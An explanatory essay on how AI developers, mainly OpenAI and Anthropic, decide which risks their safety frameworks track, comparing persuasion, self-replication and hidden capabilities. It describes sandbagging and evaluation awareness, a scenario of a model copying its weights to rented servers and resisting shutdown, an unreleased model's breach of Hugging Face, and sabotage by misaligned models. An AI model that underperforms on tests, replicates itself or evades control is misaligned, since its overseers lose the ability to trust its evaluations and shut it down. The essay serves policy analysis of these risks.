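# Persuasion, self-replication and hidden capabilities: how AI developers choose which risks to track, and why some are harder to test safely

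## Risk categories, capability tests and the three capabilities compared

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the dangerous abilities OpenAI tests its AI models for. OpenAI removed persuasion from the main list, which now has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company measures these for every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards against them. It classed self-replication and deliberate underperformance on tests as "Research Categories", meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking.

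*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), which announced the change, says the company still addresses persuasion through rules on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to meet Californian and European rules. It covers harmful manipulation and "loss of control", the category for people becoming unable to direct, change or shut down a model. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for the company's work on the most serious risks.

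### From threat model to safeguard

The Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic published the first ones in late 2023. More than a dozen companies had followed by June 2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. These policies cover harms that would be very large and also fast or irreversible, that a model would make markedly more likely than existing tools do, and for which someone can describe a believable route from the model to the damage. They leave most of AI's problems to ordinary risk management.

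A threat model describes how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe, and the rest of a framework depends on it. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and work out how an AI model might help cause it, or start from what models can do and project how someone might misuse them. The Forum recommends doing both. In OpenAI's biological threat model, a person with basic technical training who could not make a weapon alone gets enough help from a model to produce a known biological agent, then uses it in an attack.

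The next element is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology when it gives such novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The threshold includes this comparison because a search engine also gives some help. "Critical" is the higher level, which a model would reach if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent.

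To find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI asks it questions, written by specialists, about the stages of building a weapon, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. It also tests whether the model can operate relevant tools. These tests stand in for giving a novice a laboratory and seeing whether they can build a weapon, which OpenAI cannot do. OpenAI runs automated tests of this kind on every covered model and decides in advance which scores count as warning signs. Slower "deep dives", such as expert probing or laboratory studies by outside groups, can check what the automated tests found. The scores alone don't decide the outcome. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, reviews the results and concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that more research is necessary.

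If the model has reached High, OpenAI must protect it against theft and put safeguards against misuse in place before release. These may include training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, or giving access only to trusted customers. If the model reaches Critical in biology, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. The Frontier Model Forum describes a second kind of threshold, applied at this point, for judging whether the model together with its safeguards is acceptable to release or train further. These rules are "if-then" commitments, meaning that they require protections if an ability appears. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced the first model to meet a Critical threshold, in cybersecurity.

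An if-then commitment is only as reliable as the test for its condition, because when testing misses an ability, the developer has no reason under its own policy to add the safeguard.

### What a capability test measures

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do unprompted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the tendency to hallucinate (to present false statements as true) as an example of a propensity in its summary of the EU's code of practice for AI developers. To measure a capability, a tester instructs the model to attempt the dangerous task and helps it along. To measure a propensity, the tester gives the model an opportunity to act, without instructing it to, and watches what it does. OpenAI's definition of self-replication covers a model acting on instruction or "at its own initiative", so a full assessment would need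 both kinds of test.

Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A model given web access, software tools and several attempts will get further than one answering a single question. OpenAI aims to match what a capable attacker could extract. It tests at the highest settings, with the best supporting software it has, and with a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Outsiders can't easily judge whether developers do enough of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a set of graded reviews, gave one company 50% for elicitation. The company's policy listed "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage" (fine-tuning is further training on selected examples), but the company lost marks because it had not linked its own effort to the effort it expected from attackers.

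The specialists' questions about laboratory work are a proxy task, a safer or simpler task that testers measure in place of the dangerous one. The other way to keep a test safe is containment, which means isolating it from real systems and people. Testers run the model's code in a sealed-off environment, or "sandbox", and cut its connection to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter version, with controls designed so that a single breach is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

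Both precautions make the tests less realistic. A proxy test can overestimate or underestimate a model's ability, just as a written exam can pass a bad driver or fail a good one. A sealed environment leaves out the real servers, companies and bystanders that make up most of the threat model. This lack of realism matters much more for some of the three capabilities in OpenAI's 2025 change than for others.

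### Persuasion, self-replication and hidden capability

Persuasion is changing people's beliefs or behaviour through communication. Most of it is harmless, and teachers and doctors do it routinely. Frameworks and lawmakers focus on a narrower category called harmful manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. For example, a criminal group could use a model to hold friendly conversations with thousands of elderly people at once, for weeks, each leading up to a transfer of savings. A political group could use the same method to influence votes. In both cases, the damage comes from many small effects on many people, even if no single conversation looks alarming.

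Self-replication is a model setting up working copies of itself on other machines. Frameworks often use the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", which also covers surviving and gaining resources. OpenAI's definition further includes resisting shutdown and committing illegal acts that together cause severe harm. For example, a model might copy its weights, the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model, onto a rented computer and start a second copy. That copy might then earn or steal money to pay for more machines. By the time engineers discover this and switch off the original, copies could be running in several countries, and nobody would have a list of them.

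A hidden capability is an ability a model has but testing does not reveal. Testing may miss it because the testers gave poor instructions, or because safety training made the model refuse questions it could have answered. Researchers worry most about another cause, sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than in real use, usually worse, so that the results are misleading. To do this selectively, a model needs some way to tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness.

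The feared harm from sandbagging is indirect. Suppose a model does badly on the biological questions, the developer releases it without the High safeguards, and months later a novice gets help from it that the testers never saw. The resulting attack would be biological, but the safeguards would be missing because the model's capability was hidden. OpenAI reasons similarly about some of its Research Categories, which may cause no direct harm but still undermine the safeguards against the tracked risks. It therefore makes some sense to treat sandbagging as a threat to the testing system, and persuasion and self-replication as things the system is supposed to detect.

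### Why a failed attempt shows only a lower bound

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do so. A model that fails has shown much less: it did not complete the task with those instructions, those tools and that number of attempts. The point can be put in symbols. Write $s(e)$ for the model's score on a task under elicitation method $e$. Its capability $C$ is the best score that any method could produce,

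$$C = \max_{e} s(e),$$

but testers try only a limited set of methods $T$, and what they observe is

$$\max_{e \in T} s(e) \le C.$$

Adding methods to $T$ can raise the observed score but never lower it. Testers cannot tell from their results how far below $C$ that score still is. OpenAI accepts this in its framework, treating any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

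The gap can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI can do, cites a 2024 finding by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that changing the elicitation made a much bigger difference on certain agent tasks than changing the model version. A score published without its elicitation conditions therefore shows only how the model performed in one test set-up. For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), which is about who should answer for AI-assisted hacking, argues that developers owe the public their results as a lower bound, along with the test conditions, so that others can see what they tried and what they left out.

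The inequality assumes that the score measures the ability in question, but proxy tasks may not measure it. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that models sometimes use shortcuts to reach the right answer to multiple-choice questions, which inflates their scores. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed method for testing dangerous capabilities, similarly criticizes the usual single measures of misuse risk. Measuring hazardous knowledge alone overstates the risk, since a model may have the knowledge and refuse to share it. Measuring the refusal rate alone can understate the risk, since a model that refuses nearly everything may give usable help on the few requests it answers. A high score on a proxy task is therefore a lower bound on the proxy ability, and is a lower bound on the dangerous ability only if someone has shown that the two go together.

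More elicitation remedies honest failures, though slowly. Sandbagging is harder to address, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical argument about how much harder. It describes examiners and examinees by which inputs they can tell apart. An examinee that draws all the examiner's distinctions and more can ignore the extra ones and answer exactly as a weaker examinee would, just as a person with full colour vision can imitate a colour-blind person on every card of an eye test. A weaker examinee cannot imitate a stronger one, because it must give the same answer to any two inputs it cannot tell apart, and an examiner who can tell them apart will notice. An examiner who looks only at behaviour therefore cannot detect a perfect imitation of a weaker model, however many questions the examiner asks.

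This result concerns what is possible in principle. Mahran's model lets the examinee adopt any strategy, including ones that a real system might be unable to work out, and it deals with telling inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task well. Actual sandbagging may be clumsy and easy to catch. Still, a developer that argues from test behaviour alone that its model lacks an ability has to assume that the model was cooperating. OpenAI's stated fallback for sandbagging, a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would score if it did not sandbag, has the same problem, because the bound has to come from something other than the test scores.

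### Three meanings of "harder to evaluate"

One capability can be harder to evaluate than another for three reasons. Testers may struggle to measure the ability, they may struggle to measure it without causing harm, or the measurement may not predict harm in the world. The *International AI Safety Report* gives reasons to separate these problems in its discussion of the "evaluation gap" between tests before release and what happens afterwards. Some tests fail to measure the ability they are named after. For some dangerous abilities, a test might require prompting the model to engage in the dangerous activity. Even a sound, harmless test can be a poor guide to real-world harm. In one study the report describes, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark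 scores stayed about the same.

Persuasion is fairly easy to measure. Researchers can record how strongly volunteers agree with a statement, show them text from a model or let them talk with it, and record their agreement again. They can mostly do this without harm if the subjects are volunteers and the topics are mild. Realistic tests are harder to run safely, because successfully manipulating unsuspecting people would itself be the kind of harm being studied. The results are a weak guide to what would happen outside the laboratory, where somebody has to get the message in front of people, who also hear competing views and have more to lose by being wrong. Researchers cannot infer from an average shift in volunteers' opinions how many people a model could persuade to hand over their savings.

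Self-replication is hard to test mainly because a full demonstration would be unsafe. If a model copied itself onto other people's machines, the test would cause the event it is meant to prevent. Testers instead rely on proxies, breaking the process into steps and measuring each one in a sandbox. They then have to argue that success or failure in the sandbox predicts what would happen in the real world, where the model would face defenders, payment systems and identity checks.

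Hidden capabilities are hard to test for because testers want to show that a model has no concealed ability, but a test result only sets a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers can train a model to conceal an ability and check whether their methods recover it. This creates a model that conceals abilities, though the testers know what it is hiding, and the same methods might not work on a model that came to underperform in some other way. Hidden capabilities also make tests of the other two capabilities less reliable, because a model could deliberately underperform on a test of self-replication or persuasion, and its low score would look the same as an accurate one.

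## How OpenAI decided in 2025 what to track

Before April 2025, persuasion and self-replication were both on OpenAI's main list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the policy, had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and "model autonomy", which included self-replication. OpenAI graded its models in each category as low, medium, high or critical. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below to be released, and high or below to be developed further.

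The company acknowledged that this was provisional. It had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and it called its boundaries between levels speculative.

### Persuasion and self-replication on the 2023 list

OpenAI defined four levels of persuasive ability by the kind of human persuasion a model could produce at almost no cost. Persuading people well normally takes effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. At the low level, a model's text is about as convincing as a poor article. At medium, it matches ordinary human persuasion, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. OpenAI likened the effect on politics, marketing and scams to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". At high, the model is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", a phrase OpenAI did not define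 but linked to dramatic effects on elections. At critical, it can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, which OpenAI thought would make it a weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets.

Researchers can test for the two lower levels by comparing a model's text with an article that a person wrote. The upper levels, at which OpenAI would have had to hold a model back, are harder to test for. Researchers have no country-wide change agents to compare a model with, and a direct test of the critical level would mean talking people into harming themselves.

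OpenAI published its grades in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Its April 2025 announcement mentions six releases with system cards: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. All six were released to the public, so under OpenAI's own release rule none can have been graded above medium on persuasion with its safeguards on. The levels above medium described a danger to elections and governments.

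In 2023, OpenAI placed self-replication under model autonomy. A model rated medium could, for example, rent a cloud server or complete a paid job on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. A model would reach critical, the highest level, if it could survive and replicate profitably "in the wild" with minimal instruction, copy itself out of the company past current security, or carry out AI research with no human help. OpenAI reasoned that such a model would be very difficult for people to control and might adapt to their attempts to shut it down. If a model could replicate in this sense, OpenAI would have had to stop developing it until safeguards brought the risk down.

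The 2023 list had no category for sandbagging, but OpenAI counted tests for deception as part of the persuasion category. This is one reason some critics later saw the removal of persuasion as a retreat on deception as well.

### The five criteria

In April 2025 OpenAI set out explicit conditions for the main list. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates is:

1. Plausible. It is possible to trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
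2. Measurable. OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe. At least one plausible threat model ends in harm that meets OpenAI's definition of "severe".
4. Net new. Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or for that cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable. Either people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

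A capability has to meet all five conditions to be tracked, so its absence from the list doesn't show which one it failed. Even a capability that is easy to measure can be left off.

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. This is close to its 2023 definition of catastrophic risk, which had the same dollar figure but referred to "many individuals" instead of thousands. Between the 2023 version, which included persuasion, and the 2025 version, which left it out, OpenAI changed how it applied the threshold more than the threshold itself. In 2025 it required a capability to have its own threat model ending in severe harm, whereas in 2023 it could include a capability as a tripwire, an early sign of some larger catastrophe.

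Both definitions are based on casualties and financial losses. A model that swung an election would meet neither unless deaths or enormous losses followed, although elections had been OpenAI's main concern when it described high-level persuasion. OpenAI has not explained how it weighed political damage in either version.

OpenAI drew its criteria partly from the Frontier AI Framework that Meta (2025) had published ten weeks earlier, which it credits in a footnote. Meta's four conditions for including a risk were that it be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI adopted the last two almost word for word, adding 2021 as an example of the baseline year. It also used numbers in place of Meta's references to large-scale and devastating effects.

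OpenAI added the requirement that a risk be "measurable". Meta already had part of this idea, since it counted a risk as plausible only if it could define a scenario that testers could simulate. OpenAI's condition is stricter because a team might simulate a scenario well and still have no score that rises and falls with the real danger.

There is a good practical case for tracking only risks that can be measured. A threshold that nobody can measure can't trigger anything, and Meta wanted to avoid spreading its efforts across theoretical risks. But a danger can then miss the list because testing methods lag behind. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its main list to its Research Categories, even though nuclear weapons clearly cause severe harm. It cited physical barriers such as access to fissile material, and said that nobody can fully study the subject outside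 a classified setting.

### Applying the criteria to the three capabilities

OpenAI published conclusions about persuasion, self-replication and sandbagging but no scoresheet, so the table provides one. "Stated" means OpenAI gave the verdict itself, and "inferred" means the verdict follows, with varying confidence, from what the company wrote elsewhere.

| Criterion | Persuasion | Self-replication | Sandbagging |
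|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes (inferred) | Threat model not yet mature (stated) | Only by way of another capability (inferred) |
| Measurable | In part (inferred) | Not yet (inferred) | Not yet (inferred) |
| Severe | No (stated) | Yes, by definition (stated) | Not by itself (inferred) |
| Net new | Probably (inferred) | Probably (inferred) | Depends on the hidden ability (inferred) |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually not (inferred) | Probably (inferred) | Depends on the hidden ability (inferred) |

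OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet its severity criterion, which was enough to exclude it whatever the verdicts on the other four. Persuasion does meet some of those, at least in part. The risk is plausible, since OpenAI itself described in 2023 how cheap and convincing text could lead to fraud, swayed elections and stolen secrets. It is only partly measurable, because researchers can measure shifts in volunteers' opinions, but these do not track severe harm as closely as the criterion requires. Propaganda and confidence tricks are ancient, but AI persuasion is arguably still "net new" because that condition takes cost and scale into account, and the 2023 definition emphasized near-zero cost. Persuasion does less well on the remedy criterion, because opinions usually change slowly enough for opponents to respond, companies to close accounts and voters to reconsider.

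Self-replication has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is severe by definition, because OpenAI counts a model as having the capability only if it can also commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The risk is probably net new. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, but none available in 2021 could make money to fund itself and devise new ways round the people trying to remove it. The risk is probably also hard to undo, given OpenAI's 2023 remarks about control. Self-replication is weaker on the first two rows. OpenAI wrote that the threat model was not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive, though it could qualify in future. The company also says that some Research Categories need more threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously. It does not name them, but self-replication is almost certainly one of them.

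The criteria are about harms, and sandbagging fits them badly because any harm it causes depends on which ability the model hides. Hiding an ability to help make biological weapons, for example, would matter far more than hiding an ability to write poetry. OpenAI includes some Research Categories only because they could undermine its other safeguards, but it does not say which ones. Sandbagging is fairly clearly one of them, because OpenAI's definition of it refers to tests losing their validity.

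The planned responses differ in the same way. If self-replication develops far enough, OpenAI plans to make it a Tracked Category, with thresholds and safeguards. For sandbagging, it lists only better elicitation or the conservative upper bound mentioned earlier, both of which address problems with the tests for other capabilities.

### The reason OpenAI gave for dropping persuasion

Under OpenAI's criteria, being measurable counts in favour of tracking a capability, so persuasion would have stayed on the list in April 2025 if it had been easy to test and had met the other conditions. OpenAI did not say that it removed persuasion because it was easy to test, or that it gave the other two problems to researchers because they were hard.

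OpenAI explained leaving persuasion out by pointing to its existing usage rules and arguing that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It cited its work with C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where images and other media came from, and its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California. It then wrote that the framework is only for risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The plural "criteria" leaves some doubt about whether severity was the only criterion they failed to meet. Nothing in the passage suggests that ease of testing played a part.

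*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI who found it reasonable to handle the risk of persuasion through terms of service. He was not named because his employer had not authorised him to speak. He said persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk of chemical, biological or cyber attack. His view makes sense if "evaluate" means predicting harm in the world, but is less convincing if it means measuring whether a text changes people's minds.

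OpenAI says it still studies its models' persuasive and "relational" capabilities, including their effects on emotional well-being, but the results can no longer trigger the framework's safeguards. In 2023, a model that scored high on persuasion would have been barred from release until OpenAI reduced the risk. Today, OpenAI would consider the same model under its usage policies.

### Self-replication without hacking

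OpenAI's definition of self-replication ends with the condition that the model must do everything the definition lists "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". If a model breaks into other people's servers to install copies of itself, OpenAI's framework treats the danger as a cybersecurity risk. If it spreads by redesigning itself to be more capable, the danger would presumably fall under AI self-improvement.

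The clause leaves replication by more ordinary means within the definition. A model might pay for computers with money it had earned or obtained by fraud, or persuade somebody to run a copy. Replication by deceiving people still counts because persuasion is no longer a Tracked Category.

OpenAI gives no reason for the exclusion, but it probably wanted to avoid counting the same danger twice, since hacking already has thresholds, tests and safeguards. OpenAI also recognises that capabilities combine. In its entry on cybersecurity, it warns that a model that hacks well and can work alone for long periods might get past sandboxes or monitoring, weakening the company's ability to track every other risk. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company.

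The exclusion leaves an odd category. To count, a model must be able to spread across the world's computers without hacking, and then kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, without help from biology or chemistry. Hacking, biology and chemistry are the most obvious routes from self-replication to catastrophe, so a mature threat model for what is left would be surprising. Part of the immaturity that OpenAI reports may come from how it drew the boundary.

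There may also be a gap between the cybersecurity and self-replication entries. The High threshold in cybersecurity is for models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Suppose a model has modest hacking skills and spreads only through poorly protected machines. It falls outside the definition of self-replication because it uses a tracked capability, and it may fall short of High because its targets are weak. On a literal reading, neither entry would then cover it. The Safety Advisory Group could still decide to act, since OpenAI allows for judgement based on all the evidence, but no threshold would require it to.

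### Objections to the new list

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, sharply criticised the persuasion decision. In his article *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem, such as large quantities of moderately persuasive text. But he argued that if a model reaches OpenAI's critical level from 2023 and can talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest, society cannot prepare a defence even with advance warning.

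Mowshowitz thought the condition that harm be instantaneous or irremediable was the only technical ground in the document for leaving persuasion out. He could see the sense of it, since a developer has less need to prepare in advance for a harm that people can deal with after it starts. But persuasion is a special case, because a remedy depends on people noticing the harm and wanting to undo it, and those who have changed their minds may not want to. A sufficiently persuasive model could also convince the people talking to it that it was not especially persuasive. He thought this problem would begin well below the critical level.

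This is a weakness in the criterion, because unlike burglary victims, people who come to believe something false don't usually ask for help. How much it matters depends on whether models come anywhere near that strength, which the 2023 levels described as a possibility without providing evidence for it. OpenAI's answer is that today's persuasion risks fall short of severe harm. That may be right, but it doesn't address Mowshowitz's main complaint, which is that such a framework is meant to watch a risk long before it becomes severe. Without a persuasion scale, OpenAI has no published level at which it would have to change course.

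Zach Stein-Perlman, who also follows company safety policies closely, came to the opposite conclusion. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written for AI Lab Watch, he said that dropping persuasion "seems right to me". He was somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive, but less worried about models that change people's views, the focus of OpenAI's old category. Both critics are concerned about a model that can manipulate the people around it, and they disagree mainly about whether the old category was worth keeping to track that risk.

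Others objected on behalf of people whom a threshold of thousands of casualties would overlook. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, or to those living under authoritarian governments. OpenAI answers this kind of objection in a footnote to its definition, saying that its wider safety work covers many harms below the severe level. That is a fair answer about where the work belongs, but it gives outsiders no standard for judging whether the company does it well.

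Mowshowitz rejected the claim that the threat model for self-replication was immature, citing a new benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence that models were getting close to the ability. He also objected to the underlying method, which he described as defending only against moves that one can lay out in detail. He called it "doomed" for autonomous systems in particular. For the same reason, he was troubled that OpenAI had removed a category called "unknown unknowns". In 2023 OpenAI had promised to keep searching for catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified. In the 2025 version, it promised to review the categories periodically and when significant new information arrives. Stein-Perlman welcomed the removal, saying that the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

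OpenAI says self-replication deserves more research and may yet qualify for tracking. Under the 2023 rules, evidence that a model could survive and replicate in the wild would have put the model at critical and called for a halt. Under the 2025 rules, the listed response to such evidence is to make self-replication a Tracked Category. OpenAI would then still have to write the thresholds and choose the safeguards. Stein-Perlman, who liked the idea of Research Categories, noted that it is unclear whether or when OpenAI will test models for them. The company promises to publish test results for every Tracked Category at each major release, but for Research Categories it promises only summaries of its findings "where feasible".

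### Objections to the testing rules

Goldman and Kahn reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests on fine-tuned models. He wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated. His criticism attracted a good deal of attention, but he was not objecting to the treatment of persuasion.

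In 2023 OpenAI committed to testing versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. In 2025 it tied the testing effort to the access that attackers will have. OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if it plans to release a model's weights, which would let anyone retrain the model. A decision to let customers fine-tune an existing model can also trigger a new assessment under the framework. This follows from the company's aim of matching what an attacker could extract, since an attacker who can't retrain a model can't make it more dangerous that way.

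That way of saving effort is defensible for an ordinary misuse risk, but less so when the worry is about the model itself. Fine-tuning is one of the elicitation methods in the set $T$ described earlier, and a developer that wants to know what a model is capable of, whoever is using it, has reason to keep every method it can practically use. Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI had ignored the fine-tuning part of its earlier commitment. If so, the 2025 version removed a promise but may have changed little in practice.

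Stein-Perlman's own objection to the testing rules was that OpenAI calls its results a lower bound while using them to decide that a model is safe enough, a decision that needs an upper bound. He proposed a safety buffer, an allowance for what better elicitation would have found. A developer with a buffer $b$ would treat the model as having reached a threshold $\tau$ whenever

$$\max_{e \in T} s(e) + b \ge \tau,$$

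so that it acts before the observed score gets there. OpenAI says that it takes the uncertainty into account in its assessments and watches for new elicitation techniques, but it does not commit itself to a margin. Choosing $b$ would be difficult. Testers might base it on how much scores have risen in the past when elicitation improved, and this would help with honest underperformance. It would offer little protection against sandbagging, because a model that is deliberately holding back could do so by more than any margin drawn from experience with models that were trying.

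Stein-Perlman's broader complaint concerned the safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI lists several claims that could show a model is safe enough: it can't act alone, it has good values, it follows instructions, people and other AI systems oversee it effectively, or it has no access to the means of doing harm. One or more of these may suffice. OpenAI offers them as examples, and its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the evidence in a given case is strong enough. Stein-Perlman found this too vague to be much of a commitment. He especially doubted the claims that rest on good behaviour in tests, since a model working against its developers might misbehave too rarely for any test to catch. OpenAI treats sandbagging as a separate research problem, but these claims depend on models not sandbagging.

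### Whether the list has changed since

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. The announcement followed an unreleased model's breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and early signs that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and that the new version would bring together its safeguards across training and release. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was already in progress and that most of the existing document dated from 2023.

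In April 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it does not appear to have done so in time. OpenAI still directed readers to the April 2025 version when it confirmed on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also keeps the three Tracked Categories of 2025. In its August announcement, OpenAI concentrated on monitoring, alignment and security during model training. It did not mention persuasion, self-replication or sandbagging, or say whether the new version would move any of them.

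## How other developers and lawmakers drew the list

Google added harmful manipulation to its list of tracked risks in September 2025, five months after OpenAI took persuasion off its main list. Anthropic has never listed persuasion, and it downgraded self-replication in October 2024, six months before OpenAI did. Meta has no category for either risk, but in April 2026 it added one for models that behave differently when tested. A month later, OpenAI published a second list that includes manipulation, to satisfy European and Californian rules.

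### How Anthropic dropped self-replication

Self-replication was most prominent in Anthropic's first policy. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, Anthropic (2023) named two general sources of catastrophic risk: deliberate misuse, and "autonomy and replication". It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. A model could reach ASL-3 either by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse or through "autonomous replication in the lab". The latter meant succeeding at half of a set of tasks covering the basic skills for gathering resources and surviving. Anthropic assumed that nobody would try to stop the model during these tasks, and noted that this assumption limited the risk considerably.

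Anthropic expected even simple security around the weights to stop a model at this level from escaping, and thought such a model was unlikely to last long in the real world. It provisionally reserved real-world replication for ASL-4, meaning that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. The laboratory threshold was therefore an early warning, much like the tripwires on OpenAI's list of the same year. If a model crossed it before the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic had to pause training.

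Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks on its own. Autonomous replication appears only in brackets, as an example of something else that might deserve attention by then. In its list of changes, Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but now believed that replication skills at the level it had first considered did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

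In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader found it "unsettling" that Anthropic had changed the threshold without explaining why, and objected that the checkpoint committed the company to no particular action. The criticism is partly fair. Anthropic gave its conclusion about the danger but little of the analysis behind it. It did attach some actions to the checkpoint, including more testing and a public update, but it only "aimed" to have the stronger security in place, or nearly so, by then.

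Anthropic revised the policy twice in the spring of 2025 without restoring the trigger. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), has the same checkpoint and the same remark in brackets. Then, in February 2026, the company rewrote the whole document. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds, and self-replication is not among them. With some rewording, the same four are in version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July:

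1. Non-novel chemical or biological weapons. The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
2. Novel chemical or biological weapons. The model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
3. Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. People rely heavily on the model and give it access to sensitive assets, and it is autonomous and devious enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
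4. Automated research and development in key domains. The model can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

The word "replication" now appears only in the record of past changes. Anthropic's main worry about a model acting on its own is now sabotage from within, such as interfering with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety. A model that engineers already trust with training and safety work could do harm without copying itself.

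The fourth threshold covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only for the ability to do AI research. One of its reasons is that this ability is "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains". Anthropic is comparing it with research in those other fields, not with persuasion or self-replication. Another of its reasons is the danger that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats.

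Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) helps explain why a model's ability to do AI research might be easier to test. For most dangerous abilities, an attacker may work much harder than the testers to draw out what a model can do, so the testers have to allow for abilities they didn't observe. Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence, alongside formal tests.

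Even so, Anthropic has struggled to define the threshold. In February 2026 it set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that this meant progress in what AI systems can do, not in researchers' productivity. In July it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and revised it again, so that it would not count if AI tools sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

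### Three treatments of persuasion

Anthropic did not include persuasion in the commitments in its 2024 and 2025 Responsible Scaling Policies. In a footnote, it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but believed the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. The 2026 thresholds mention manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do. For instance, a developer arguing that its models will not commit sabotage could offer evidence that they have no propensity to manipulate their users. Anthropic has no threshold for people using a model to manipulate others.

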